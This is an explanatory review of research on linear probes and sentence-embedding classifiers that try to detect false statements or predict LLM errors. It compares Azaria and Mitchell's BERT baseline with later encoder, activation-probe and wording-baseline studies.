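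Azaria and Mitchell wanted to flag false statements as an LLM produces them, but their main dataset consists mostly of filled-in templates. For a second test, they gave OPT a true statement from outside the dataset and let it write the next sentence. After removing sentences that stated no fact, they had 245. Three people checked these against the web, agreeing 97.8% of the time on average, and the majority judgment became the label. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe 14 times on all six topics of the original dataset, without any of the new sentences, and averaged the results.

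| | Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 (%) | AUROC | Accuracy, tuned cut-off (%) | Average tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.2 | 0.599 | 57.1 | 0.94 |
| OPT, layer 16 | 55.7 | 0.661 | 65.0 | 0.81 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 60.3 | 0.718 | 65.9 | 0.91 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 61.3 | 0.744 | 69.9 | 0.88 |
| OPT, layer 28 | 63.6 | 0.761 | 71.3 | 0.88 |
| OPT, last layer | 61.9 | 0.759 | 70.5 | 0.87 |

Since 48.6% of the sentences are true, a classifier that always answered "false" would be 51.4% accurate, slightly more than BERT. But BERT's AUROC of 0.599 is above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

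The cut-off explains most of the discrepancy. The probes on OPT's activations labeled about 70% of the sentences as true, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that they were accepting any plausible sentence. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off for each probe, and every probe improved when tested on the remaining 70% (roughly 170 sentences). The BERT probe needed a cut-off of 0.94, so it must have been giving high scores to both true and false sentences.

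For the main dataset, the 2023 paper reports only accuracy at the usual cut-off, not AUROC, so BERT's 54.3% may understate how well its probe ranked the statements. The activ  probes would probably score higher on AUROC too, so this is no reason to expect the gap between them and BERT to close.

Some of the labels are debatable. All three judges marked as false the claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine per day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to label the same 245 sentences, and its labels matched the judges' on 84.4% of them.

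### What they concluded, and which BERT they used

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that LLMs internally represent whether a statement is accurate, and that a probe could use this representation to filter out false statements before users see them. They did not conclude that sentence embeddings lack information about truth. They do not mention BERT in the abstract or the conclusion, where they compare with few-shot prompting. In the results, they describe BERT as only slightly better than guessing on the main dataset and call the baselines ineffectual on the sentences that OPT wrote. The preprint's remark about meaning and truth only explained their choice of baseline, and they did not test why BERT scored low.

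The conclusion that embeddings do not encode truth is therefore the reader's own inference from BERT's score of 54%. It is a large inference, because BERT's developers did not train it to give similar sentences similar vectors. The baseline did not include Sentence-BERT or SimCSE, although both were available by 2021.

Azaria and Mitchell also do not state which BERT model they used or how they pooled its token vectors. The original BERT release included a base model with 768 numbers per token and a large model with 1,024. With 768 inputs, the "identical" classifier would have about 238,000 weights, compared with 1.09 million for the one trained on LLM activations. Pooling could matter more, because if they used the vector at the start marker, an average over the tokens might have scored higher.

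Servedio and colleagues obtained the code on request and found that it takes the LLM vectors from the last token. They describe the baseline as the same classifier trained on BERT activations, but don't specify which version of BERT was used or how its activations were pooled.

### The reproduction

The original code draws false values at random without a fixed seed, so Servedio and colleagues could not regenerate the statements exactly and used the published dataset. They trained 20 probes for each layer instead of three. The averages barely changed, at 54.3% for BERT, 71.1% for OPT's layer 20 and 82.8% for Llama-2's layer 16.

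BERT's scores on single topics were less stable. Its score on animals rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, which took the topic from its worst to nearly its best, while its score on companies fell from 55.3% to 53.0%. The order of topics by BERT score is therefore mostly noise, and explanations of why BERT did slightly better on one topic than another are not worth much.

On the 245 sentences, BERT's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 55.2%, but its AUROC (0.609) and its accuracy with a tuned cut-off (56.9%) hardly changed, so the weak ranking signal appeared again. The advantage of OPT's layer 28 over the other layers, which Azaria and Mitchell had called statistically significant, held up less well. In the reproduction, the last layer matched layer 28 on accuracy and slightly beat it on AUROC (0.772 to 0.769).

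The reproduction makes it unlikely that the gap was due to a coding error or chance. But it used BERT again, so it doesn't show how encoders trained for similarity would perform. Servedio and colleagues focused on testing the activation probes on harder statements.

### Later tests with similarity encoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 topic-by-topic test with a similarity encoder in place of BERT. Researchers still use the classifier on activations; *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, applies it to newer LLMs such as Llama-3.2-1B. The closest tests with similarity encoders use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

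Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, studied five contrastively trained encoders but no LLM activations. A logistic regression on embeddings of TruthfulQA answers reached an AUROC of 0.731. Cosine similarity between question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.365, so false answers tended to lie closer to the question than true ones. Marín had predicted that embeddings would not separate a wrong answer from a right one with the same form and vocabulary, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. Marín attributes the 0.731 to the annotators' writing style.

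*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison, although its subject is flaws in benchmarks. Namjoo and colleagues trained the same logistic regression on frozen vectors from each of nine models. BGE-large is a BERT-type similarity encoder, and BGE-Multi-Gemma2 is a similarity encoder built on Google's LLM Gemma 2. ModernBERT is an updated BERT without similarity training. The other six are generative LLMs with 0.5 to about 4 billion parameters. The training data were the 790 TruthfulQA questions that come with one correct and one incorrect answer.

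Namjoo and colleagues tested the probes on two new sets of 131 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. A probe gets a pair right if it scores the true answer higher, so guessing gives 50% and a badly placed cut-off doesn't affect the result. The "natural" pairs cover ordinary facts from twelve subject areas. The "adversarial" pairs cover misconceptions, and an LLM worded their false answers like typical true answers in TruthfulQA, with features such as an opening "no", hedges and greater length. They also retrained the probes on 476 of the original pairs, chosen so that these features hardly differed between true and false answers.

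| Pairs correct (%) | Natural, full training set | Natural, cleaned training set | Adversarial, full training set | Adversarial, cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 64.9 | 60.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| ModernBERT | 53.4 | 48.1 | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| Six LLMs, average | 64.0 | 62.1 | 46.3 | 56.5 |
| Six LLMs, range | 61.1–67.9 | 58.8–67.2 | 26.7–58.8 | 45.0–63.4 |

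On the natural pairs, both similarity encoders do as well as the LLMs. ModernBERT stays near chance, as BERT did in 2023. This result is consistent with the 2023 gap coming from the choice of BERT rather than from a weakness of embeddings in general.

However, a classifier trained on the full set using only six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, was correct on 59.5% of the natural pairs. The encoders and the LLMs scored only a few points higher, which could be chance with 131 pairs. They may have scored about the same as each other because neither provided much information beyond the wording.

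Namjoo and colleagues also put the LLMs at a disadvantage they did not have in 2023 by using each model's last layer, averaged over all tokens. In Azaria and Mitchell's results, Llama-2's last layer scored 71.1%, 12 points below its layer 16. A probe on the best layer might have outperformed the encoders again.

Neither the embeddings nor the LLM activations did consistently better on the adversarial pairs. BGE-large, trained on the full set, ranked the false answer higher in about two-thirds of them, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in nearly three-quarters. Both had evidently learned the wording typical of true answers. BGE-Multi-Gemma2 beat all six LLMs, but it is larger than any of them, and Namjoo and colleagues did not test Gemma 2 without the contrastive training. ModernBERT did better on the adversarial pairs than on the natural ones, which is hard to explain if both sets measure how well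 its vectors encode truth.

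## The case that embeddings do predict truth

Since 2024, several groups have trained classifiers on sentence embeddings and reported scores well above chance, sometimes higher than those from LLM activations. These results are the main evidence against the view that embeddings encode meaning but not truth. However, only some of the classifiers predict whether a statement is true. Others predict whether a particular LLM will answer a question correctly, or whether an LLM will agree with a true statement.

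### What the classifiers predict

Researchers can train a classifier to predict whether a statement is true, whether an LLM's answer is correct, or whether an LLM affirms a statement, and success with one of these labels does not guarantee success with another. For example, an LLM might answer "Curaçao" when asked which country Oranjestad is in, then "yes" when asked whether Oranjestad is a city in Aruba. The statement "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is true and the LLM affirms it, but the LLM's answer about the country is incorrect.

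Azaria and Mitchell labeled statements by whether they were true. In one experiment in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a close substitute, labeling factual statements written by LLMs by whether a reference source supported them.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) predicted whether an LLM's answer to a question was correct, using activations from an LLM that had read both. A question and its answer amount to a statement, so a perfect truth detector would also be perfect at this task.

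Other researchers gave their classifiers only the question (for example, Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*; Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026, *Masked by Consensus*). A question such as "Which country is Oranjestad in?" is neither true nor false, so a truth detector would be no help. The classifier has to predict whether a particular LLM tends to get such questions right.

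Sharma and colleagues also took true facts from databases and predicted whether an LLM would affirm them. A perfect truth detector would give all these facts the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

| What the classifier predicts | Input | Would a perfect truth detector succeed? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Statement | Yes | Azaria and Mitchell; Sharma and colleagues, facts written by LLMs |
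| Whether an LLM's answer is correct | Question and answer | Yes | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Whether an LLM will answer correctly | Question only | No | Seo and colleagues; Ashuach and colleagues |
| Whether an LLM affirms a true fact | Fact | No | Sharma and colleagues, database facts |

### Facts written by LLMs

Sharma and colleagues wanted to find gaps in an LLM's knowledge without running the LLM on every fact. Their method, PEEK (Proxy Embeddings to Estimate Knowledge), trains one linear layer on embeddings from an existing encoder. They tried six sentence encoders.

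The experiment closest to testing truth used an existing dataset of biographies and other descriptions written by five LLMs. The dataset's creators had broken these texts into short claims, called atomic facts, and ChatGPT had labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference source.

| AUROC for supported facts | MPNET | GIST | MXBAI | GTE | Linq | NVE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
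| Alpaca | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.899 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| StableLM | 0.712 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| ChatGPT | 0.679 | 0.680 | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| Vicuna | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.869 |
| InstructGPT | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.848 |

Even the lowest of these scores is above BERT's 0.599 on OPT-generated sentences. GTE, Linq and NVE2, which are built on generative LLMs, average about 0.85. If the scores measure what they appear to, a linear probe can extract a good deal of information about truth from a sentence embedding.

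Sharma and colleagues' classifier may instead have learned whose biographies are usually unsupported. They randomly assigned 80% of the facts to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, so facts about the same person could end up in different sets. Suppose an LLM invented most of a 30-fact biography of an obscure footballer. About 24 of the facts would go into the training set and three into the test set. The classifier could learn from the 24 that sentences with this footballer's name are usually unsupported, and then label the three test facts correctly without any information about his life. Putting all the facts about each person into the same set would rule this out, but Sharma and colleagues report no such test for these biographies.

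The test sets were also small. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 193 facts for Alpaca, 368 for Vicuna, and sizes in between for the other three LLMs. A difference of one or two points between encoders is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The gap between the encoders built on LLMs and the others is more convincing because it appears in the results for all five LLMs.

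For StableLM's facts, MPNET, GIST and MXBAI all have an accuracy of exactly 83.72%, which fits 216 correct labels out of 258. They probably tied because their classifiers gave every fact the same label, which was correct for 216 of them. This makes the accuracy figures less impressive, especially as the best encoder, GTE, labeled only about six more facts correctly. However, the AUROC for the three tied encoders ranges from 0.71 to 0.80, well above chance, so their embeddings still helped to rank the facts by how likely they were to be true.

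An "unsupported" claim can also be true, since a reference source can leave out true information. Sharma and colleagues did not check how well a classifier would do using the wording alone. LLMs may be right more often when they make a vague claim, such as that a person was a footballer, than when they give an exact date of birth.

### Facts that an LLM affirms

For their other main experiment, Sharma and colleagues took facts from DBpedia and YAGO, two databases derived largely from Wikipedia. They used templates, such as one for a person's place of birth, to turn the entries into sentences. They then asked LLMs either whether each sentence was true or whether it was false, choosing the wording at random. They recorded a fact as known if the LLM answered "yes" to the first wording or "no" to the second.

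The templates sometimes produced oddly worded "facts", such as "Biddeford is a type of city". An LLM that rejected this statement would count as lacking knowledge about Biddeford, so the labels reflect both the LLM's knowledge and its response to odd wording.

The baseline was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using the best of layers 10, 20 and 30. Sharma and colleagues used it to predict the answers of Llama itself, and of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with and without step-by-step reasoning. Comparing six encoders with the baseline on these five sets of answers gives 30 comparisons for each database. The encoder had the higher AUROC in 28 of the 30 on DBpedia, but in only 10 on YAGO.

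| AUROC for an LLM affirming a fact | Llama activations | Lowest encoder | Highest encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.808 |
| DBpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.865 |
| DBpedia, GPT-4o | 0.586 | 0.681 | 0.820 |
| YAGO, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.692 |
| YAGO, GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.731 | 0.830 |
| YAGO, GPT-4o | 0.665 | 0.608 | 0.650 |

On both databases, the best encoder predicted Llama's answers better than Llama's own activations did, but the DBpedia figures show signs of a problem. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifiers on GIST, GTE and MXBAI are all 90.42% accurate, which again suggests that each gave one answer throughout. Yet the reported score for always giving the more common answer is 66.67%, and a classifier that gives only one answer cannot beat that on the same facts. Sharma and colleagues may therefore have tested the encoders and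 the baselines on different facts, in which case the comparison with Llama's activations is unfair.

The YAGO figures do not have this inconsistency, but those for the GPT models are consistent with a test set of only 121 facts. Sharma and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 5 points of AUROC, more than many of the gaps between the encoders and the activations.

The training and test facts also overlap more in DBpedia than in YAGO. Of the 347 people, places and other entities in DBpedia's test facts, 156 also appear in its training facts, compared with 21 of 230 for YAGO. Some of the encoders' advantage on DBpedia may come from these repeated names, although two databases are too few to be sure.

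The encoders predicted the answers of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only about as well as chance, with an AUROC close to 0.5 on both databases. Sharma and colleagues explain that this model got only about half the facts right, so predicting its answers was like predicting random numbers. That can't fully explain the result, because the Llama baseline reached 0.670 on DBpedia. The answers must have followed some pattern that the classifiers on embeddings missed.

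Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on the database facts that bears more directly on truth. They trained a probe on Llama's activations to separate true facts from false ones, then trained the encoders to reproduce the probe's scores. The average error was between 0.47 and 0.57, but they give no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether this is good.

### Answers to exam questions

Kapoor and colleagues were the first of these groups to compare embeddings with activations. They wanted LLMs to attach a reliable confidence score to each answer. They trained on about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU is normally multiple choice, but they made an open-ended version in which the LLM writes its own answer and GPT-3.5 Turbo grades it.

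Kapoor and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in training a small neural network on frozen activations, then replaced the activations with embeddings from Sentence-BERT or OpenAI's commercial encoder. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on either kind of embedding did about as well as those trained on activations from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The scores appear only in a chart, so the size of any remaining difference is unclear.

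They also fine-tuned the LLMs to answer a written question about whether a given answer was correct. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of weights to the model and trains only those. The fine-tuned LLMs did much better than the classifiers trained on embeddings or on the frozen LLMs' activations, which were level with each other.

The activations might also have done better if Kapoor and colleagues had taken them from a middle layer instead of the last one, which had done worse in the 2023 experiment.

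### Topic difficulty

A classifier can predict an LLM's mistakes without judging any of its answers. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a friend, Alice, who speaks many languages with varying success. Someone who knows only English can record how often she makes mistakes in each language. When she speaks, they can recognize the language by its sound, without understanding what she says, and look up her error rate for that language.

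Recognizing the topic can be enough for a respectable score. Suppose an LLM answers 100 history questions and gets 80 right, and 100 mathematics questions and gets 30 right. A classifier gives every history answer one score and every mathematics answer a lower one. There are 110 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones, which makes 9,900 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. In 5,600 of these, the correct answer is about history and the incorrect one about mathematics, so the classifier ranks them properly. In 3,700, both are from the same subject and the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is

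$$\frac{5600 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3700}{9900} \approx 0.75$$

Sentence embeddings are well suited to this because they reflect what a text is about. Kapoor and colleagues used a linear classifier on OpenAI embeddings to sort questions into four broad subject areas. They trained it on just ten questions from each of the 57 subjects.

To find out how much topic difficulty contributed to their results, they ran a swapped-answer test. They replaced each of the LLM's answers in the fine-tuned model's training data with an incorrect option but kept the original labels. For example, if the LLM had correctly answered "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, the training example might now show "Sydney" but still be labeled "correct". Since every answer was now wrong, the model could not use the answers to predict the labels and could learn only which questions the LLM tended to get right.

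The model trained on swapped answers did about as well as the classifier on frozen activations. It did significantly worse than the model trained on the original answers, which must therefore have learned something about whether answers fit their questions. But the embeddings had scored no better than frozen activations, so a model that learned only from the questions could match them too. The embeddings could have reached their scores without containing information about whether an answer is true. They may still contain it, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

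Seo and colleagues measured the effect of the question more directly. They embedded questions with a 22.7-million-parameter version of Sentence-BERT and trained a classifier on the embeddings to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier never received an answer, so its score could not reflect whether the answer was true. They also trained a classifier on Llama's own activations. They divided the data again so that the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions.

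| AUROC for Llama answering correctly | Sentence-BERT, original split | Sentence-BERT, new subjects | Llama activations, original split | Llama activations, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.616 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.847 | 0.686 |

(For Mintaka, the new split also leaves out questions that offer two choices.)

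On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Sentence-BERT came within about six points of Llama's activations on the original split. Llama got nearly all the questions right in some subject areas and nearly all wrong in others, so recognizing the subject area was almost enough to predict whether an answer was right. When the test questions came from new subject areas, Sentence-BERT fell close to chance. The activations lost 18 points, which suggests that much of their score had also come from recognizing the subject area, but they kept a larger share of their score than Sentence-BERT did.

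Seo and colleagues found other ways to predict mistakes from the question. An LLM that guesses will get about half of all two-choice questions right but almost no open ones, so the form of the question helps predict whether the answer will be right. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers. If a question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and the dataset accepts only "physics", an LLM that gives another correct answer may be marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete answer lists.

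After the new split, Sentence-BERT still scored 0.58 to 0.62. Seo and colleagues suspect that shortcuts they have not identified explain these scores. They assume that such a small encoder holds too little knowledge to matter, which is plausible but untested. Larger encoders might do better on new subjects.

Kapoor's and Seo's results both suggest caution about PEEK. Some people, places and types of fact are harder for LLMs than others, and an embedding can reveal which of these a sentence is about. DBpedia has 470 types of relation, such as "birth place" or "associated band", and a linear layer could learn how often an LLM affirms each type. If an encoder's vectors reflect how famous someone is, this shortcut could even work for people missing from the training data.

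### Whether an LLM has private knowledge of its mistakes

Some researchers explain the success of activation probes by supposing that an LLM's activations contain information about whether its answer is right, and that no other model could get this information from the text. If this were the whole explanation, sentence encoders could never match activation probes, because an encoder is always a different model from the one that gave the answer.

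The evidence mostly goes against the idea that an LLM can predict whether its own answers are correct better than another LLM can. Kapoor and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral-7B predicted whether Llama-2-7B's answers were correct better than a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B did. In a larger comparison, *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama-3-70B would be right on MMLU. Llama's accuracy was 77.6% and Qwen's was 78.2%, about what they would have scored by always predicting success. Their AUROCs were also almost the same, at 0.747 and 0.753.

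When the predictors could also read Llama's answer, Qwen, the outside model, did better than Llama, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. In a test of five smaller LLMs without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. Its AUROC for Mistral-7B's answers was 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

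Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the records of eight LLMs. On MMLU it was on average 2.2 points more accurate than models each trained on one LLM's record. Its accuracy was seven points higher when it was given the chosen answer along with the question, so it did more than recognize hard questions. The wording of the full response also helped, perhaps because phrases such as "I believe" signal doubt. It ranked answers to TriviaQA's trivia questions as well as a model trained on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, even though it had no training on TriviaQA itself.

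Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen vectors of questions to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. The vectors came from the LLM itself, one of the other two LLMs, or the sentence encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The encoder's vectors worked as well as the LLM's own activations in mathematics and only slightly worse on factual questions. Activations from another LLM worked as well as the LLM's own for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions.

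But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that an outside model could predict whether an LLM would be right even if the LLM had private knowledge, because the LLMs were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. If Llama's activations revealed perfectly whether Llama would be right, and nothing specific to Qwen, they would still predict Qwen's result about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one LLM was right and the other wrong.

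On factual questions of this kind, an LLM's own activations slightly outperformed those of the other LLMs. In a version of the test with a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over the layers. It was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with the LLM retrieving facts that the others lack. There was no advantage in mathematics. The test could not include the encoder because the encoder does not answer questions, so it has no answers that could differ from an LLM's.

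*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results, this time for predicting correctness from the early part of an answer. It examined a model that runs its layers several times over. For answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens, a probe on the activations predicted whether the result would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier on the words of the question and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. However, a fine-tuned language model predicted better than that classifier from the same text, and across questions the activations did not beat every such model. The activations still carried some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, where topic difficulty cannot help. Only 45 of the 412 answers were incorrect, so these figures are imprecise.

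An outside model's activations can also work without fine-tuning. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) gave a text to a separate "observer" LLM and used a linear probe on its activations at the final full stop to detect claims that the preceding text did not support. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) averaged a middle layer's activations over all the tokens of a response to get a single vector, much like an embedding. They trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700 from six LLMs. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across the four observers tested. Leaving one of the six LLMs out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

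When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observers whether a response was supported, the AUROC was at most 0.728. However, their label is whether a response agrees with the documents supplied with it, not whether it is true. The observer could read those documents, whereas a probe on "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" depends on what the model learned in training. Rathmayr and colleagues also did not test the activations of the LLMs that wrote the responses, so their results do not show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer's activations instead.

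Neither OPT nor Llama-2 generated the city and animal statements used in the 2023 tests, and nor did BERT, so private knowledge is a poor explanation for the scores. An encoder is therefore not at a disadvantage merely because it is a separate model. If it does worse than an LLM, it more likely has learned fewer facts, or a probe cannot easily extract the facts it has learned from its vectors.

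## The case that wording explains many of the scores

A probe can score well without any information about the facts if the true and false statements in a test set are worded differently. Suppose every true statement is worded like "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and every false one like "Oranjestad is actually a city in Cuba". A classifier could label all of them correctly by checking for the word "actually". Embeddings and LLM activations both reflect wording, so a probe on either could learn this cue. Some researchers argue that many of the high scores come from such cues rather than from information about whether the statements are true.

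Common test sets contain surface differences between true and false answers. The question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023) includes false answers that ChatGPT was instructed to write. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that these average 66 characters, while the correct answers average 14. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. On a balanced set, a rule that accepts only answers under 25 characters would be right about 92.5% of the time.

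The pattern also appears in newer data. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. Answers the filings do not support average 76.5 words, and faithful ones average 35.

Cues this strong make even a perfect score hard to interpret. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four test sets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The rival detectors all depend on an LLM too, so we can't tell from the comparison how well a rule based on length would have done.

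### Floor, ceiling and normalized score

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalized score is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

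The result is 0 for a probe that matches the floor, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that scores below the floor.

For statements, Garg restricts the description to surface wording. Garg counts single words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters, and gives more weight to those that few statements contain. Garg then trains a linear classifier, a small neural network and two classifiers built from decision trees to predict truth from these counts, picks the one that does best on data held out from the training set, and tests it once. Its score is a text floor, a baseline that uses no language model.

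Word counts preserve almost all the information in a short statement, so a person who knew some geography could judge most statements from them. The classifier has only the information in its labeled examples. It can learn that "Cuba" often appears in false statements, but it has no way to learn where Oranjestad is. If a probe on activations is more accurate, the LLM has probably contributed facts from its training or a computation on the words.

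The ceiling is harder to estimate. Garg sets it at 100%, since the facts settle whether a statement is true, but this can make a probe look worse than it is. If an LLM has never learned a tenth of the facts, a probe that extracts everything the LLM has learned and guesses the rest will average 95%. With a floor of 50%, its normalized score is only 0.90, even though there was nothing more to extract. If the four classifiers fail to detect a subtle cue, the floor is too low and the normalized score too high. Garg therefore treats the normalized scores for published LLM probes as approximate.

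Garg also tested the method on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several simulated studies, where both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, a probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that it predicts, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalized score changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82. The raw score fell because the noisier data contained less information, of which the transformer still extracted about the same share.

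### Text floors for the Geometry of Truth statements

Garg computed text floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth in LLM activations. About half the statements in each dataset are true.

| Statements | Text floor, accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 46 | 40–52 |
| The same, with "not" | 45 | 39–50 |
| Spanish–English translations | 65 | 52–76 |
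| The same, with "not" | 49 | 38–62 |
| One number is larger than another | 99 | 97–100 |
| One number is smaller than another | 97 | 96–99 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 56 | 50–62 |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | 53 | 48–59 |
| Companies | 53 | 46–59 |
| Common claims | 62 | 59–65 |
| CounterFact, a set of mixed facts | 53 | 52–54 |

On most of these datasets, wording alone barely helps predict whether a statement is true. The company statements come from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, so Garg's result on them gives a wording-only baseline for one of the six topics in the 2023 experiment. BERT's 55.3% on companies is within the interval around that baseline, while Llama-2's 86.6% is far above it. Garg's classifier also had an advantage, because it trained on other company statements, whereas Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on the other five topics. Word patterns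 of this kind are therefore a poor explanation for Llama-2's score.

The number comparisons are different because a sum of word scores is enough to solve them. In a statement such as "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two", a linear classifier can add points for a large first number and subtract them for a large second one. It can identify the second number from pairs of adjacent words such as "than fifty".

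The same approach fails on cities because exchanging the countries in two true statements can make both false, while the sum of the scores for the cities and countries stays the same. Exchanging the second numbers in two true comparisons never makes both false. Suppose that $a > b$ and $c > d$. If "$a$ is larger than $d$" and "$c$ is larger than $b$" were both false, then $a \le d < c \le b < a$, which is impossible.

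A probe that scores 99% on number comparisons may have learned no more than this sum, whether it uses embeddings or activations. The normalized score doesn't help, because a probe can beat a floor of 99% by at most one point. Garg had the same problem with published probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an LLM's activations. The probes are 91% to 98% accurate, but the text floors are 92% to 98%. Differences of a few points produce normalized scores from 0.27 to −1.17, so Garg compares the raw scores instead. The conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so the high accuracies don't show whether the LLM represents them.

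### Text floors in transfer tests

Transfer tests are more informative because a cue in one set of statements may be absent from another. Garg trained the word-pattern classifiers on one dataset and tested them on a second. Garg then compared the results with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for probes on two sizes of Llama-2.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor (%) | Llama-2-13B (%) | Llama-2-70B (%) |
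|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, larger and smaller | Translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two tests, the word patterns score at chance while the activation probes are nearly perfect, with normalized scores of 0.92 to 0.98. The number comparisons are the clearest example, because their wording predicts almost every answer within the training set but can't predict whether a Spanish word has a particular English meaning. A probe that had learned only which number words tend to come first would have failed on translations. This is the best evidence against the view that wording explains the activation probes' high scores.

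In the last two tests, however, the probes score almost as low as the classifiers. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements learns to label a statement true when the bigger number comes first. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes every such statement false, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. The probe on Llama-2-13B scores only 7%. Adding "not" to the city statements causes a similar failure. Garg's classifier had memorized some pairs of cities and countries as true or false, and "not" reverses all those labels. Its accuracy drops to 35%, and the probe on Llama-2-70B reaches only 37%.

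Similar scores show that a probe on activations can learn something that stops working when the form of the sentence changes, but they do not prove that the probe used the same cue as the word patterns. The training data for the two successful tests included both forms. A classifier trained on both "larger" and "smaller", or on statements with and without "not", cannot rely on a cue that reverses between them.

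Garg compares these floors only with probes on LLM activations. A similarity encoder tested in the same way might do as well as Llama-2 or fall to chance.

### BERT as the floor

The same formula can be applied to the 2023 experiment, with BERT's average of 54.3% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. OPT's best layer averaged 71.0%, and Llama-2's best layer averaged 83.0%:

$$\frac{71.0 - 54.3}{100 - 54.3} \approx 0.365 \qquad\qquad \frac{83.0 - 54.3}{100 - 54.3} \approx 0.628$$

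By this measure, OPT's activations cover just over a third of the distance between BERT and a perfect score, and Llama-2's cover nearly two-thirds. Measuring from guessing (50%) instead of from BERT would raise the two figures only to 0.42 and 0.66. These are averages, and the results differ widely by topic. Llama-2's activations cover 0.83 of the distance on cities and 0.30 on chemical elements.

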